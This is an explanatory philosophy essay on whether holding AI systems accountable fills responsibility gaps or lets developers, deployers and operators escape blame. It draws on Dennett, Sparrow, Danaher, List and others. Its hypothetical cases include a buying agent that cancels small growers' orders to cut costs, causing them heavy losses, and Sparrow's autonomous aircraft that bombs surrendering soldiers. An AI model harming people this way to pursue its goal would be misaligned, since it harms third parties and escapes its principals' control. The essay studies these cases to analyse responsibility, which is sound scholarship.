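# Does holding AI systems accountable fill responsibility gaps or shift blame away from people?

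## The question and its terms

When an AI system causes harm, people look for a person or company to hold legally or morally responsible. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and lawyers have argued over what to do when there isn't one, and some now hold that people may hold the AI system itself accountable. This could give people something to blame when no human deserves it, but it could also let those who built, sold and ran the system escape blame they deserve.

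In an invented case, a flower wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of its buying. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, and this one places and cancels orders without asking for approval each time. Its instructions are to fill every customer's order at the lowest cost per stem. One Friday market prices dip, and the agent cancels the wholesaler's standing orders with eleven small growers and books cheaper flowers for Monday. Every customer gets flowers, but the growers have cut stock and no buyer over the weekend, and they lose $200,000.

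Nobody told the agent to drop the growers or foresaw that it would. The developer, the company that built the agent, had run it through thousands of trial purchases without seeing anything like this. The wholesaler was the deployer, the party that puts a system into use, and had followed the developer's guide. The operator, the employee who supervised the agent that day, was watching a screen that showed every order as filled.

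### From explaining an act to holding its source to account

The agent cancelled the orders because it had the goal of cutting the cost per stem and the information that Monday's flowers were cheaper. An engineer could in principle answer instead with billions of numerical parameters and the arithmetic that turned Friday's prices into a cancellation, but that would help almost nobody understand why it happened. The shorter explanation is more useful. We can also use it to predict that the agent will probably cancel again at the next dip in prices, and probably won't if the growers start charging a cancellation fee larger than the saving.

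The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as having beliefs, goals and enough rationality to act on them, and predicts its behavior on that basis. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Dennett's test, by which an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". A volcano doesn't qualify, because physics predicts its behavior better. People and complex animals do, and so does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in 1997, Dennett (2020) credited the machine, rather than its designers, with that win because it was the machine that found the winning moves.

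Stance-based accountability is the further view that people may hold a system to account if the intentional stance explains its behaviour well, whatever the system is like inside. The flower case shows why this view is attractive. No person had a reason for dropping the growers that Friday, and the only reason anyone can give for it is one that explains what the agent did. If accountability follows the reasons behind an act, the agent is the one to hold to account.

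Dennett was slower to take that step. He asked whether Deep Blue's "skeletal" beliefs and desires would satisfy the law's demand for a guilty mind, and answered "Not quite". For moral responsibility he also required higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, which let an agent notice and criticise its own habits. Deep Blue showed little sign of it. List similarly distinguishes an intentional agent from a moral agent, which can judge its options right or wrong and act on that judgment.

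Other writers reject holding current AI systems accountable. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires states that mean something to the agent itself and acts that the agent can own. He argues that a language model, which draws each next piece of text from a learned probability distribution, has neither. Keshet considers the intentional stance a tool for prediction that does not settle questions of responsibility. In his view, responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

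Even if the intentional stance explains the flower agent well, and that is enough to make it a proper target of blame, the growers have still lost money, and it is still unclear what the developer, the wholesaler and the employee at the screen deserve.

### Four things called responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the growers' loss?" has at least four readings, and each can have a different answer.

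On the plainest reading, the question is whose act the cancellation was. On the stance-based view, the agent is the source of the act, but that by itself carries no demand or penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the view of the philosopher Gary Watson, who separates an actor's link to an outcome from accountability. For Watson, accountability needs a social setting where people require certain conduct of one another and react when they don't get it.

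A second reading is about answerability, meaning who the growers may demand an explanation and a justification from. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener uses a case from Bernard Williams to distinguish this from blame. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver has done nothing wrong, but the parents may still demand an answer, and the driver would wrong them by dismissing the death as bad luck. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. If so, the developer, the wholesaler and the operator may all owe the growers an answer, however careful each of them was. Kiener expects that AI will make many people responsible, and that the difficulty will be how to deal with so many. Kiener concedes that most philosophers don't accept answerability without fault as a genuine form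 of moral responsibility.

Deserving blame or punishment requires more. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, standard theories generally require that the person caused the outcome, intended it, had control over it and knew what was going on. It seems doubtful that the people in the flower case meet the last three conditions.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to suffer a penalty for it, and it can exist with little or no moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate it with responsibility as a whole. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of liability far exceeding fault. A victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a poor one. Under the rule that American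 lawyers call joint and several liability, the victim may collect the remaining $99,000 from the rich defendant alone.

So the growers might recover all their losses from a wholesaler that deserves no blame, or they might get a full, honest explanation from everyone but no money. An AI agent may own nothing it could use to pay them, even if people treat it as the source of the act and even as blameworthy for it.

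### Gaps, scapegoats and crumple zones

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, though no human meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias, quoted by Oimann and Tollon, described a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. List uses a more exact definition from Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when a "merely minimal agent", one that can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility, does something; nobody else is fully responsible for it; and a normal human being who had done the same would have been. The flower case fits this definition if the people in it were careful, since a human buyer who dropped eleven growers on a Friday afternoon to save a few cents a stem would bear considerable responsibility.

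A retribution gap arises when people want someone punished for a harm but nobody is a fitting target of punishment. The gap can remain after compensation. The growers may have their money back and still want someone to suffer for what happened that weekend. The desire for punishment is more pressing when autonomous weapons cause the harm than in the growers' case, and philosophers have argued that such weapons create both kinds of gap.

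If such gaps exist, holding the AI accountable looks like a way to fill them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes such a case, recommending that wherever an AI agent could do significant harm, states and third parties should have ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. The concern is that an agent might keep running after its owner can no longer be found. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if culpability were the main test of who pays, the people who design and operate agents could absolve themselves by pointing to the agents' relative autonomy.

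An AI system is a scapegoat when it takes blame that people deserve, and the argument about such scapegoats predates current AI. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, named the computer as scapegoat among four barriers to accountability. The others were the many hands that go into any large program, the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards, and a software industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the scapegoat argument. Computers have taken over tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to perform. When such a task goes wrong, the computer takes the place of the person who would once have been to blame, and it is often the most immediate cause of the harm. Once people have blamed the computer, they stop looking for other explanations, and "the further role and responsibility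 of human agents tend to be underestimated", in Nissenbaum's words.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death but intends nothing. The premise of stance-based accountability distinguishes the flower agent from the bullet, because the agent is hard to predict without asking what it wants, and nobody predicts a bullet that way. If we accept that premise, blaming the agent is no longer a mistake about what kind of thing it is.

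The rest of Nissenbaum's argument still holds, because an inquiry that stops at one culprit can miss others even when that culprit is guilty. A bank may dismiss a junior trader who did break the rules and never ask who set the trader's limits or ignored the alarms. The trader is guilty, but is also a scapegoat for the part of the blame that belongs to others. A defender of stance-based accountability therefore can't answer Nissenbaum just by showing that AI systems are real agents.

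*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attributing an accident to a self-driving car's "poor judgment" can shift blame away from the developers, the company and the operators.

Blame can also fall unfairly on a person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. In the flower case, this would be the employee at the screen, whom the wholesaler might dismiss for failing to stop something the screen did not show. In practice, preventing either scapegoating of the AI or unfair blame of the operator can encourage the other. If a rule forbids ever blaming the AI, people who want a culprit will still look for one, and the employee is the nearest candidate.

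### Divided or added

Whether blaming the AI harms anyone depends largely on whether the total amount of blame is fixed. If it is, any blame given to the AI leaves less for people. Otherwise, the AI could be blamed without reducing the blame on the developer and the wholesaler.

Some institutions divide responsibility by design. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors allocate fault in percentages among a victim, a deployer, a user and an AI system, so assigning 30% to the AI leaves only 70% for the other three. Compensation is also limited, since the growers lost $200,000 and can claim no more than that, but joint and several liability can make more than one party liable for the whole sum.

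The blame a person deserves doesn't seem to be a share of a fixed total. Suppose two employees, neither aware of the other, each sabotage the wholesaler's cold store on the same night, and either act alone would have ruined the stock. Neither employee is only half to blame. If it had taken both acts to ruin the stock, each employee would have contributed less to the loss and would perhaps deserve less blame, but the same would be true if the other cause had been a blown fuse. Each employee's blame depends on what that person caused, controlled and could have foreseen, not on whether someone else is also to blame.

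The same reasoning applies to the developer of the flower agent. The agent's autonomy may well have reduced what the developer could control or foresee. If so, the developer deserves less blame, whether or not anyone regards the agent as more than a machine. On this argument, holding the agent accountable as well does not reduce the developer's blame any further, so a developer who says "the AI did it" has not yet offered a defence.

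The argument assumes that people are responsible, or not, before anyone reacts to them. Oimann and Tollon trace a long dispute over this assumption. P. F. Strawson held in 1962 that our practices of holding one another responsible, in which resentment is central, determine who is responsible. On a crude reading, if the public came to resent AI agents instead of their makers, the makers would be less responsible. Philosophers who side with Strawson usually avoid this result by requiring that the resentment be fitting as well as common, but they must then explain what makes it fitting. Stance-based accountability faces a similar problem because it also starts from how people treat a system and sets aside its inner nature. Its defenders must explain why the public's habits can make an AI accountable but cannot excuse its developer.

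And what people deserve is one thing, what they get another. Anger fades, investigators have budgets, and a newspaper has room for one headline. Blame that could be added in principle may still divide in practice, which is all that Nissenbaum's argument needs. Philosophy can't settle how often that happens. It takes experiments, court decisions and the record of actual incidents, and three questions help in reading them:

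1. Was there a gap before anyone blamed the AI? If some person already deserved the blame, the AI can at most be a further culprit, and it may be a scapegoat.
2. Did blaming the AI do the work that the missing blame should have done? That work might be an explanation for the victims, a punishment that satisfies them, money, or a warning that makes the next harm less likely.
3. Who escaped as a result? A developer whose contract already ruled out any claim has escaped, but blaming the AI is not the reason.

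The answers would be different in the flower case if an engineer at the developer had written to a manager in March that the agent treated standing orders as free to cancel, and the manager had not replied. There would then be no responsibility gap, because the manager would be responsible. The growers might still be right to blame the agent, on the premise granted above, and the trade press might still write about the agent. Whether the manager escaped blame would depend on whether anyone still asked for the developer's email.

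## An autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

In the best-known case for a responsibility gap, no human appears to have done anything wrong. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a pilotless military aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The orders were clear and the targeting worked. The AI understood the situation and the likely results, and it had a reason for acting. Sparrow suggests several possible reasons, such as that guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources, that the deaths would frighten onlooking troops, or that the AI wanted revenge for robots lost in battle. None of these would justify the bombing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

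Sparrow was writing about future weapons, but the case is less remote now. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) cites a report by United Nations experts on Libya about a Kargu-2 drone that may have hunted down retreating soldiers without any data link to its operator.

Sparrow describes the AI's reasons from the intentional stance. In a footnote that refers to Dennett, he explains that these are the reasons an observer would attribute to the aircraft. The aircraft itself might only be running a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. The weapon therefore meets the condition for stance-based accountability. Sparrow still denies that anyone can hold it responsible, so the case is a good test of what the stance-based view would change.

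Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. One reason is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility disrespects them by treating them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The other is that courts can't prosecute war crimes without identifying someone who committed them. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but argues that using a type of weapon would be wrong if it usually made it impossible to find a responsible person.

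### Who could stand trial

The argument from loss of control had appeared three years earlier, in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

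This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns in service. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The operator did nothing unusual. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The lift learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer has to permit some errors for it to work. If it uses a neural network, engineers can't read off what it has learned and can only test it from outside. Matthias concludes that such machines open a responsibility gap, and that society won't give them up because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger, a point later critics would build on.

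Sparrow reasons similarly about the aircraft's programmers. If they warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the military took on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care.

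That points to the commanding officer, the answer Sparrow notes armed forces prefer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own target. Its autonomy also isn't just another kind of inaccuracy, because armies want more autonomous weapons for their potential to be better at telling soldiers from civilians. The officer's orders influence what the aircraft does without determining it, so Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the aircraft's choice. A rule that a human must approve every strike would help for a while, but Sparrow expects the speed of air combat and the ease of jamming radio links to push armies towards dropping it.

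The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that anyone responsible must be a fitting target of blame and possibly of punishment, so the aircraft can be responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. An army could restrain it, give it electric shocks or destroy it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but Sparrow doesn't count them as punishment unless the machine suffers. A grieving relative would not accept that leaving its gears unoiled made it suffer. Sparrow also offers a test. If we had really punished the aircraft and then learned that another one nearby had dropped the bomb, we should feel that we had seriously wronged the first and owed it recompense. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would still put a person at risk.

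Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders don't fully control child soldiers, who make some decisions of their own, but the children don't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, so using them would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is punished.

### The desire to punish someone

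Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), takes the problem out of war and applies it to self-driving cars, factory robots and other everyday machines. Danaher is not worried about compensation, because the law can require companies to pay without proof of fault, or a public insurance fund can pay. Punishment is harder to arrange. The argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame and punish, either that agent or someone responsible for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think this is right.
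2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will want to blame and punish robots, or their manufacturers and programmers.
4. But neither the robots nor those people will be appropriate targets.
5. If people look for an appropriate target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the growing use of robots will create retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the penalty on how blameworthy the offender is rather than on how well it will deter others. The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states that blame requires. The makers would deserve retribution only if they intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent, because ordinary negligence isn't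 enough. Even if they deserve some blame, it may be far too little for the gravity of the harm, and it is spread over a large team. Danaher accepts that makers will sometimes deserve punishment, and claims only that such cases become harder to establish as robots do more on their own.

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who wants to punish only those who deserve it, has no reason to object here, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The danger comes from people who still want someone to punish. They may lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves, or they may settle for a scapegoat.

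Danaher describes how both people and robots could become scapegoats. Courts might stretch the law to convict makers who did nothing seriously wrong. Danaher cites the precedent of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the victors of the Second World War executed for his troops' crimes. Yamashita may not have known about the crimes, because his communications had broken down. A manufacturer might also design robots to draw blame away from itself, including blame it deserved. In experiments Danaher cites, people blamed robots more when the robots looked human or didn't explain what they were doing.

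### What a guilty machine would add

Under stance-based accountability, Sparrow's reason for excluding the machine does not hold. The aircraft bombed prisoners for a reason, so people may hold it to account even if it feels nothing. This leaves open whether doing so would provide the punishment, the answer to the relatives and the deterrent that Sparrow wanted from a responsible party.

A defender of the view could say that punishment needn't hurt. It might be enough to frustrate the goals that explain the aircraft's behaviour, for instance by grounding an aircraft that is trying to fly missions. Sparrow allows that a theory of punishment aimed at rehabilitation might not require suffering, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to Sparrow's objection by defending the punishment of such machines. But grounding a guilty aircraft looks the same as withdrawing a faulty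 one. If the air force scrapped the wrong aircraft by mistake, most people would regret the expense but would not think anyone had wronged the aircraft.

The defender could insist that the air force had wronged the aircraft, because the stance that gives it goals also gives it interests. In that case the aircraft is a soldier whose destruction matters, and Sparrow's point about moral persons applies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says more simply that there is no point in calling something responsible if other people's reactions can't affect it. The chapter doesn't rule out machines that feel pain, but it doesn't regard feeling pain as enough for responsibility. A dog feels pain, but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

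The stance-based view would give the victims' relatives something Sparrow said they were entitled to, the reasons for the deaths. "It calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much" is a reason that no human in the story had. But an investigator can report that reason without blaming the aircraft, and blame usually aims at more than information. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys philosophers' accounts of the purpose of blame. According to Fricker, blame aims to make wrongdoers feel remorse, so it would fail with an aircraft that can't feel any. According to Smith, blame is a protest that seeks acknowledgement from either the wrongdoer or the moral community. Relatives who blamed the aircraft could succeed in that kind of protest even if the aircraft felt nothing, because other people would hear them, but they could make the same protest against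 the army.

It is also uncertain whether blaming the aircraft would satisfy the relatives. People tell researchers that they want to punish machines, but Danaher suspects that doing so would leave them dissatisfied, as fining banks did after the 2008 financial crisis, when the public wanted individual bankers to suffer. He compares people who found satisfaction in punishing robots to Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a BBC comedy who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and thinks they would be fooling themselves in much the same way. The comparison is weaker if we accept the intentional stance, because the aircraft had reasons for what it did and the car had none. The relatives would then be right that the aircraft chose to drop the bombs, but they could still be wrong to think that being punished meant anything to it.

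An AI that responds to incentives might be deterred by the threat of a penalty, as the flower agent probably would be by a cancellation fee. Gogoshin reports that Dennett justifies human punishment similarly, on the grounds that even roughly rational agents avoid actions that bring them penalties. But engineers can change an aircraft's goals directly, so penalizing it would be a roundabout way to do that. The people who most need a reason to act are those who decide whether to make that change.

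Blaming the aircraft could also do harm. Sparrow says that where an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". Sparrow's gap arises partly because this premise excuses the officer, while the aircraft can't take the blame instead. If we keep the premise but hold the aircraft accountable, it takes all the blame and the officer still goes free, with a better excuse than before because there is now a culprit to point to.

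Sparrow admits in a footnote that the premise is an oversimplification, because others may share responsibility for helping an agent or for creating the circumstances in which it acts. That fits the earlier example of the two saboteurs. If responsibility can be shared this way, the aircraft's autonomy doesn't clear the officer either, and the argument for a gap has to rely on the officer's lack of control. Someone who wants to blame AI systems can't assume that responsibility is exclusive to show there is a gap, then drop that assumption when critics say the AI has become a scapegoat.

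### Whether anyone is missing

Several philosophers think that the humans in such cases have enough control. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about gaps to say when they occur and why they matter. According to the survey article *Responsibility Gaps*, Königs considers the gap illusory because the harm comes from the recklessness or malice of developers or users. On this view, the officer and the manufacturer in Sparrow's case were reckless, and so are to blame, if they sent the aircraft out knowing there was a serious risk that it would kill prisoners and had no good reason to take that risk.

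Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, develops this reply by distinguishing strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which is partial or indirect. Matthias assumes that responsibility requires strong control. Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough, and that an officer who decides whether, when and where the aircraft flies has it. Khomkhunsorn also thinks that people who use AI where it clearly puts lives at risk should be able to foresee harm. If there was no intention, negligence or recklessness, and the harm was entirely beyond anyone's control, it was a blameless harm, as when a careful driver hits a pedestrian who runs into the road. People may grieve over such a death, but they would be wrong to demand that someone take the blame.

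Danaher anticipated part of this reply. He argued that it would be unfair to call everyone who builds a highly autonomous machine reckless, because we don't treat the makers of other useful but dangerous devices that way, and designers couldn't reasonably expect some of the machines' behaviour. The comparison with a road accident also has a weakness, particularly for anyone who accepts the intentional stance, because the aircraft chose to bomb the soldiers, while nobody in the accident chose to kill the pedestrian. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap makes the same distinction, since it applies only where a minimal agent acted.

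But animals also act for reasons in this sense. If a keeper carelessly leaves a cage open and a tiger kills a visitor, the best explanation of the attack mentions what the tiger wanted. A human who did what the tiger did would be a murderer, but the keeper is guilty only of carelessness. Few people think this leaves a gap in responsibility for murder. Either the definition is wrong to count such cases as gaps, or such gaps are common and we tolerate them. A defender of the gap can answer that nobody builds tigers and sends them to make decisions about prisoners. That is true, but this difference is a reason to look more closely at the people who built and sent the aircraft.

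Köhler, Roughley and Sauer state the dispute more exactly. As *Responsibility Gaps* reports their view, a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold someone accountable to a certain degree, but either no one is a fitting candidate or the candidates deserve less than that. Critics can therefore argue that there is a fitting person to hold accountable, or that people first wanted too much blame. Khomkhunsorn counts all three among those who think AI has not fundamentally changed how responsibility works. In their terms, the tiger's keeper deserves less blame than a murderer, and most people, on reflection, would not want the keeper to be blamed more than that.

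Two papers from 2025 suggest that the idea of a gap treats different problems as one. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI gap reduces to one of two older problems. If we look only at individuals, the problem is that many people contributed. Otherwise, we have to accept that groups can be responsible as groups. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the problem of many contributors as a lack of knowledge: several people are responsible, but it is hard to tell who is responsible for what, and to what extent. An army with that problem needs a better investigation, and convicting the aircraft would reveal nothing about the people involved. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

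Keshet also leaves responsibility with people and institutions, but does so by denying that a language model owns its acts. Königs and Khomkhunsorn don't need to deny that an AI system can own its acts, because the officer could have been reckless to send the aircraft even if it was a real agent with its own reasons.

Khomkhunsorn does think AI opens other gaps. People who rely heavily on an automated system may stop seeing its results as their own, which creates a "moral buffer" between them and what they do. Blaming the aircraft could make this worse, because it would give an officer who already feels distant from the bombing an official reason to feel that way.

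### Too many people with something to answer for

Kiener, who expects too many responsible people rather than too few, adapts the lorry case to AI by making the lorry self-driving. Engineers wrote the software that controls it, testers simulated rare conditions, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, interface designers decided which warnings the user would see, and the user was more or less attentive. All of them contributed to the outcome, and many had a duty to guard against accidents. The list for the military aircraft would be similar and would include the officer.

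Kiener defends answerability without fault using the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it, even if the failure was justified. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow or make it up to them. Similarly, a driver whose precautions failed should do the next best thing, which includes explaining what happened to the family and assuring them that the driver took care and respects their rights. Kiener also discusses David Shoemaker's opposing view, on which people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and nothing in the careful driver's judgment led to the death.

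If Kiener is right, some of Sparrow's demand can be met without blaming the machine. People would accept responsibility for sending the aircraft and would owe the relatives an explanation. Their own motives would not explain why it bombed surrendering men, but they could report the aircraft's reasons. This reply is limited because an answer may require little. Kiener thinks "I did my best, but I failed" can sometimes be a large part of one. The relatives might hear this from thirty sincere people and still have nobody to punish, so a retribution gap could remain.

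Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) faces the same difficulty. According to the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that some apparent gaps in blame close once we include other practices, such as giving reasons. The survey replies that if there are several kinds of responsibility, meeting the need for one doesn't meet the need for another. People who want redress may not accept an explanation instead.

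### Whether a missing culprit is a loss

The relatives' desire to punish may not deserve to be satisfied. In a 2020 paper that Gogoshin discusses, Steven Kraaijeveld offers a debunking argument against retributive intuitions, which holds that their source gives us no reason to trust them. Research that Danaher himself cites could support such an argument. It suggests that punishment activates the brain's reward circuits and that people readily see agents behind events that have none. If the desire for a culprit comes from these tendencies, it may be a poor guide to whether there is one.

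Gogoshin is sceptical of blame in general, arguing that the practice has documented harms and that its value lies in encouraging responsible behaviour and reducing harm. On this view, AI doesn't threaten those benefits by leaving some acts without a culprit. Gogoshin still takes seriously the idea that people who do grave and malicious harm can't be allowed to get away with it, but believes that justice is possible without retribution or even punishment. Gogoshin also cites Königs's reply to Danaher that sanctions can be justified purely by forward-looking aims, such as preventing further harm, and can still satisfy the public's desire for justice.

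The best answer to these sceptics is that the desire for retribution won't disappear just because a philosopher has shown it to be unfounded. Danaher grants that people could learn to accept that nobody deserves punishment, but the courts have to keep their trust in the meantime. Königs's solution also carries a risk. Preventing the next bombing can justify a sanction, but if the sanction falls on an innocent officer mainly because the public is angry, it is scapegoating with prevention as the excuse. Sparrow's demand partly survives scepticism about retribution too, because it concerned respect for the dead as well as punishment.

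Danaher later argued that some gaps are welcome, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some decisions do serious harm whichever way they go. People can make these choices and bear the burden themselves, pretend there was no real dilemma, or hand the choice to someone or something else. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher sometimes prefers to hand it to a machine because the machine feels no anguish, and people are spared a burden that may be heavy even when they choose rightly. This might apply to a hospital that has one ventilator and two dying patients. It doesn't help with Sparrow's aircraft, because killing surrendering soldiers is already illegal and is not one side of a tragic dilemma.

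The responsibility gap in the hospital case is welcome only if it is left unfilled, because blaming the machine for the patient's death would bring back the search for a culprit that Danaher wanted to avoid.

The main argument for blaming AI systems is that someone ought to take the blame and no human can. If the officer was reckless, the argument fails because a human can take the blame, and blaming the aircraft as well can at most add a second culprit. If no human was at fault and nothing is lost by having no one to blame, blaming the aircraft solves no problem. Someone could still say that the aircraft is guilty because it killed for bad reasons, but that claim doesn't depend on whether the officer is also guilty. The case for legal penalties on AI systems would then depend on the penalties' effects.

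A military court would not know at the start whether any human was at fault. It would have to find out what the manufacturer saw in testing, what the manufacturer told the air force and what the officer had read before the flight. If the air force could close the case by convicting the aircraft, it would have less reason to keep records of these things.

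## Corporations held responsible in their own right

Courts already convict companies, which are non-human agents. Companies plead guilty, pay fines and sometimes lose their licences. People also blame a company for an oil spill without having any particular employee in mind. This practice is much older than AI, so it offers some evidence on whether blaming a non-human agent fills a responsibility gap or helps people escape blame.

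Philosophers often discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left Zeebrugge for Dover in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized soon after leaving the harbour, killing almost 200 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains in the fleet had asked for warning lights, but managers ashore had not fitted any. List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". The courts held nobody responsible to an extent that matched the disaster. To convict the company, prosecutors first had to find a guilty individual senior enough to represent it, and they could not find one.

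### When individual blame falls short

The example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* and developed a theory of group agency with List. They hold that an organisation can be an agent with its own goals, and that blaming individuals for what it does is sometimes not enough. Every member may have acted reasonably in the circumstances, or been only slightly at fault, even though together they caused great harm. The blame they deserve may then seem too little for the harm.

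An organisation can even do something that none of its members thinks right. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he performed a certain act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But two of the three judges accept each claim, so a court that votes on the claims separately and bases its verdict on the results will find him liable. If the verdict ruins an innocent person, each judge can truthfully say that it went against their opinion.

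List still holds individuals responsible for a group's action if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. The judges might deserve some blame for their voting procedure, and the ferry company's managers for not fitting the lights. Even so, List argues that the individuals' combined responsibility may be less than we would expect if one person had done the same harm.

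A shortfall in individual responsibility doesn't prove that an organisation is responsible. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. The victims might want someone to blame, but a chance crowd can't be culpable. Defenders of corporate responsibility therefore need a separate argument that companies are fit to be held responsible. Pettit argues that companies are "conversable", meaning that other people can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back, and that any conversable agent is fit to be held responsible. A company's ethics committee, for example, can consider a complaint, decide that the company acted wrongly and change its policy.

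The ferry case is a less convincing example than the case of the judges. List treats the individuals as blameless for the sake of argument, but managers who ignored requests for a warning light look negligent. If they were negligent, people who deserved blame escaped legal responsibility, and convicting the company would not by itself have corrected that.

### From companies to AI systems

In 2021 List extended this reasoning to AI. The argument begins with the question of which things are agents at all, and for organisations it has three steps:

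1. We can't make sense of how certain organisations behave without treating them as agents with intentions.
2. If we can't explain how something behaves without supposing that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these organisations really are agents with intentions.

Philosophers call this an indispensability argument. List supports the first step with examples from social science. Economists explain firms as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. The second step relies on a comparison with physics, where we believe in gravity because we can't explain certain phenomena without it. This reason for belief is only provisional because our best theories may change.

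AI researchers also describe their systems as agents, and List thinks the more sophisticated ones qualify. An agent in this sense needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. The flower agent had all three. Dennett's test supports the same conclusion, though Dennett thinks passing it is enough to make a system an agent, while List treats passing it only as good evidence that the system has the necessary states.

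List suggests that an organisation is a kind of AI system whose "hardware" is people instead of circuits. On that view, the law held artificial agents responsible long before computers existed.

None of this makes the flower agent responsible for what it did. Intentional agency is a low bar, and in *Group Responsibility* List says that even a thermostat can meet it, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating up or down. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must meet further conditions:

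- It can judge its options right or wrong, and it responds appropriately to those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to that information.
- It has control over which option it chooses.

Animals pursue goals but don't make moral judgements, so List doesn't hold them responsible.

List's view conflicts with stance-based accountability, which doesn't require moral judgement. List would ask whether the flower agent could have judged that dropping eleven growers on a Friday was wrong, and kept the orders for that reason. In 2021 List saw a big gap between systems that pursue goals and systems that are moral agents. Today's language models can write a good argument that the growers deserved notice, but List's condition also requires such judgements to guide what a system does. An agent that explains why a cancellation would be unfair and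 then cancels anyway may be a wrongdoer, or it may only be good at writing about fairness.

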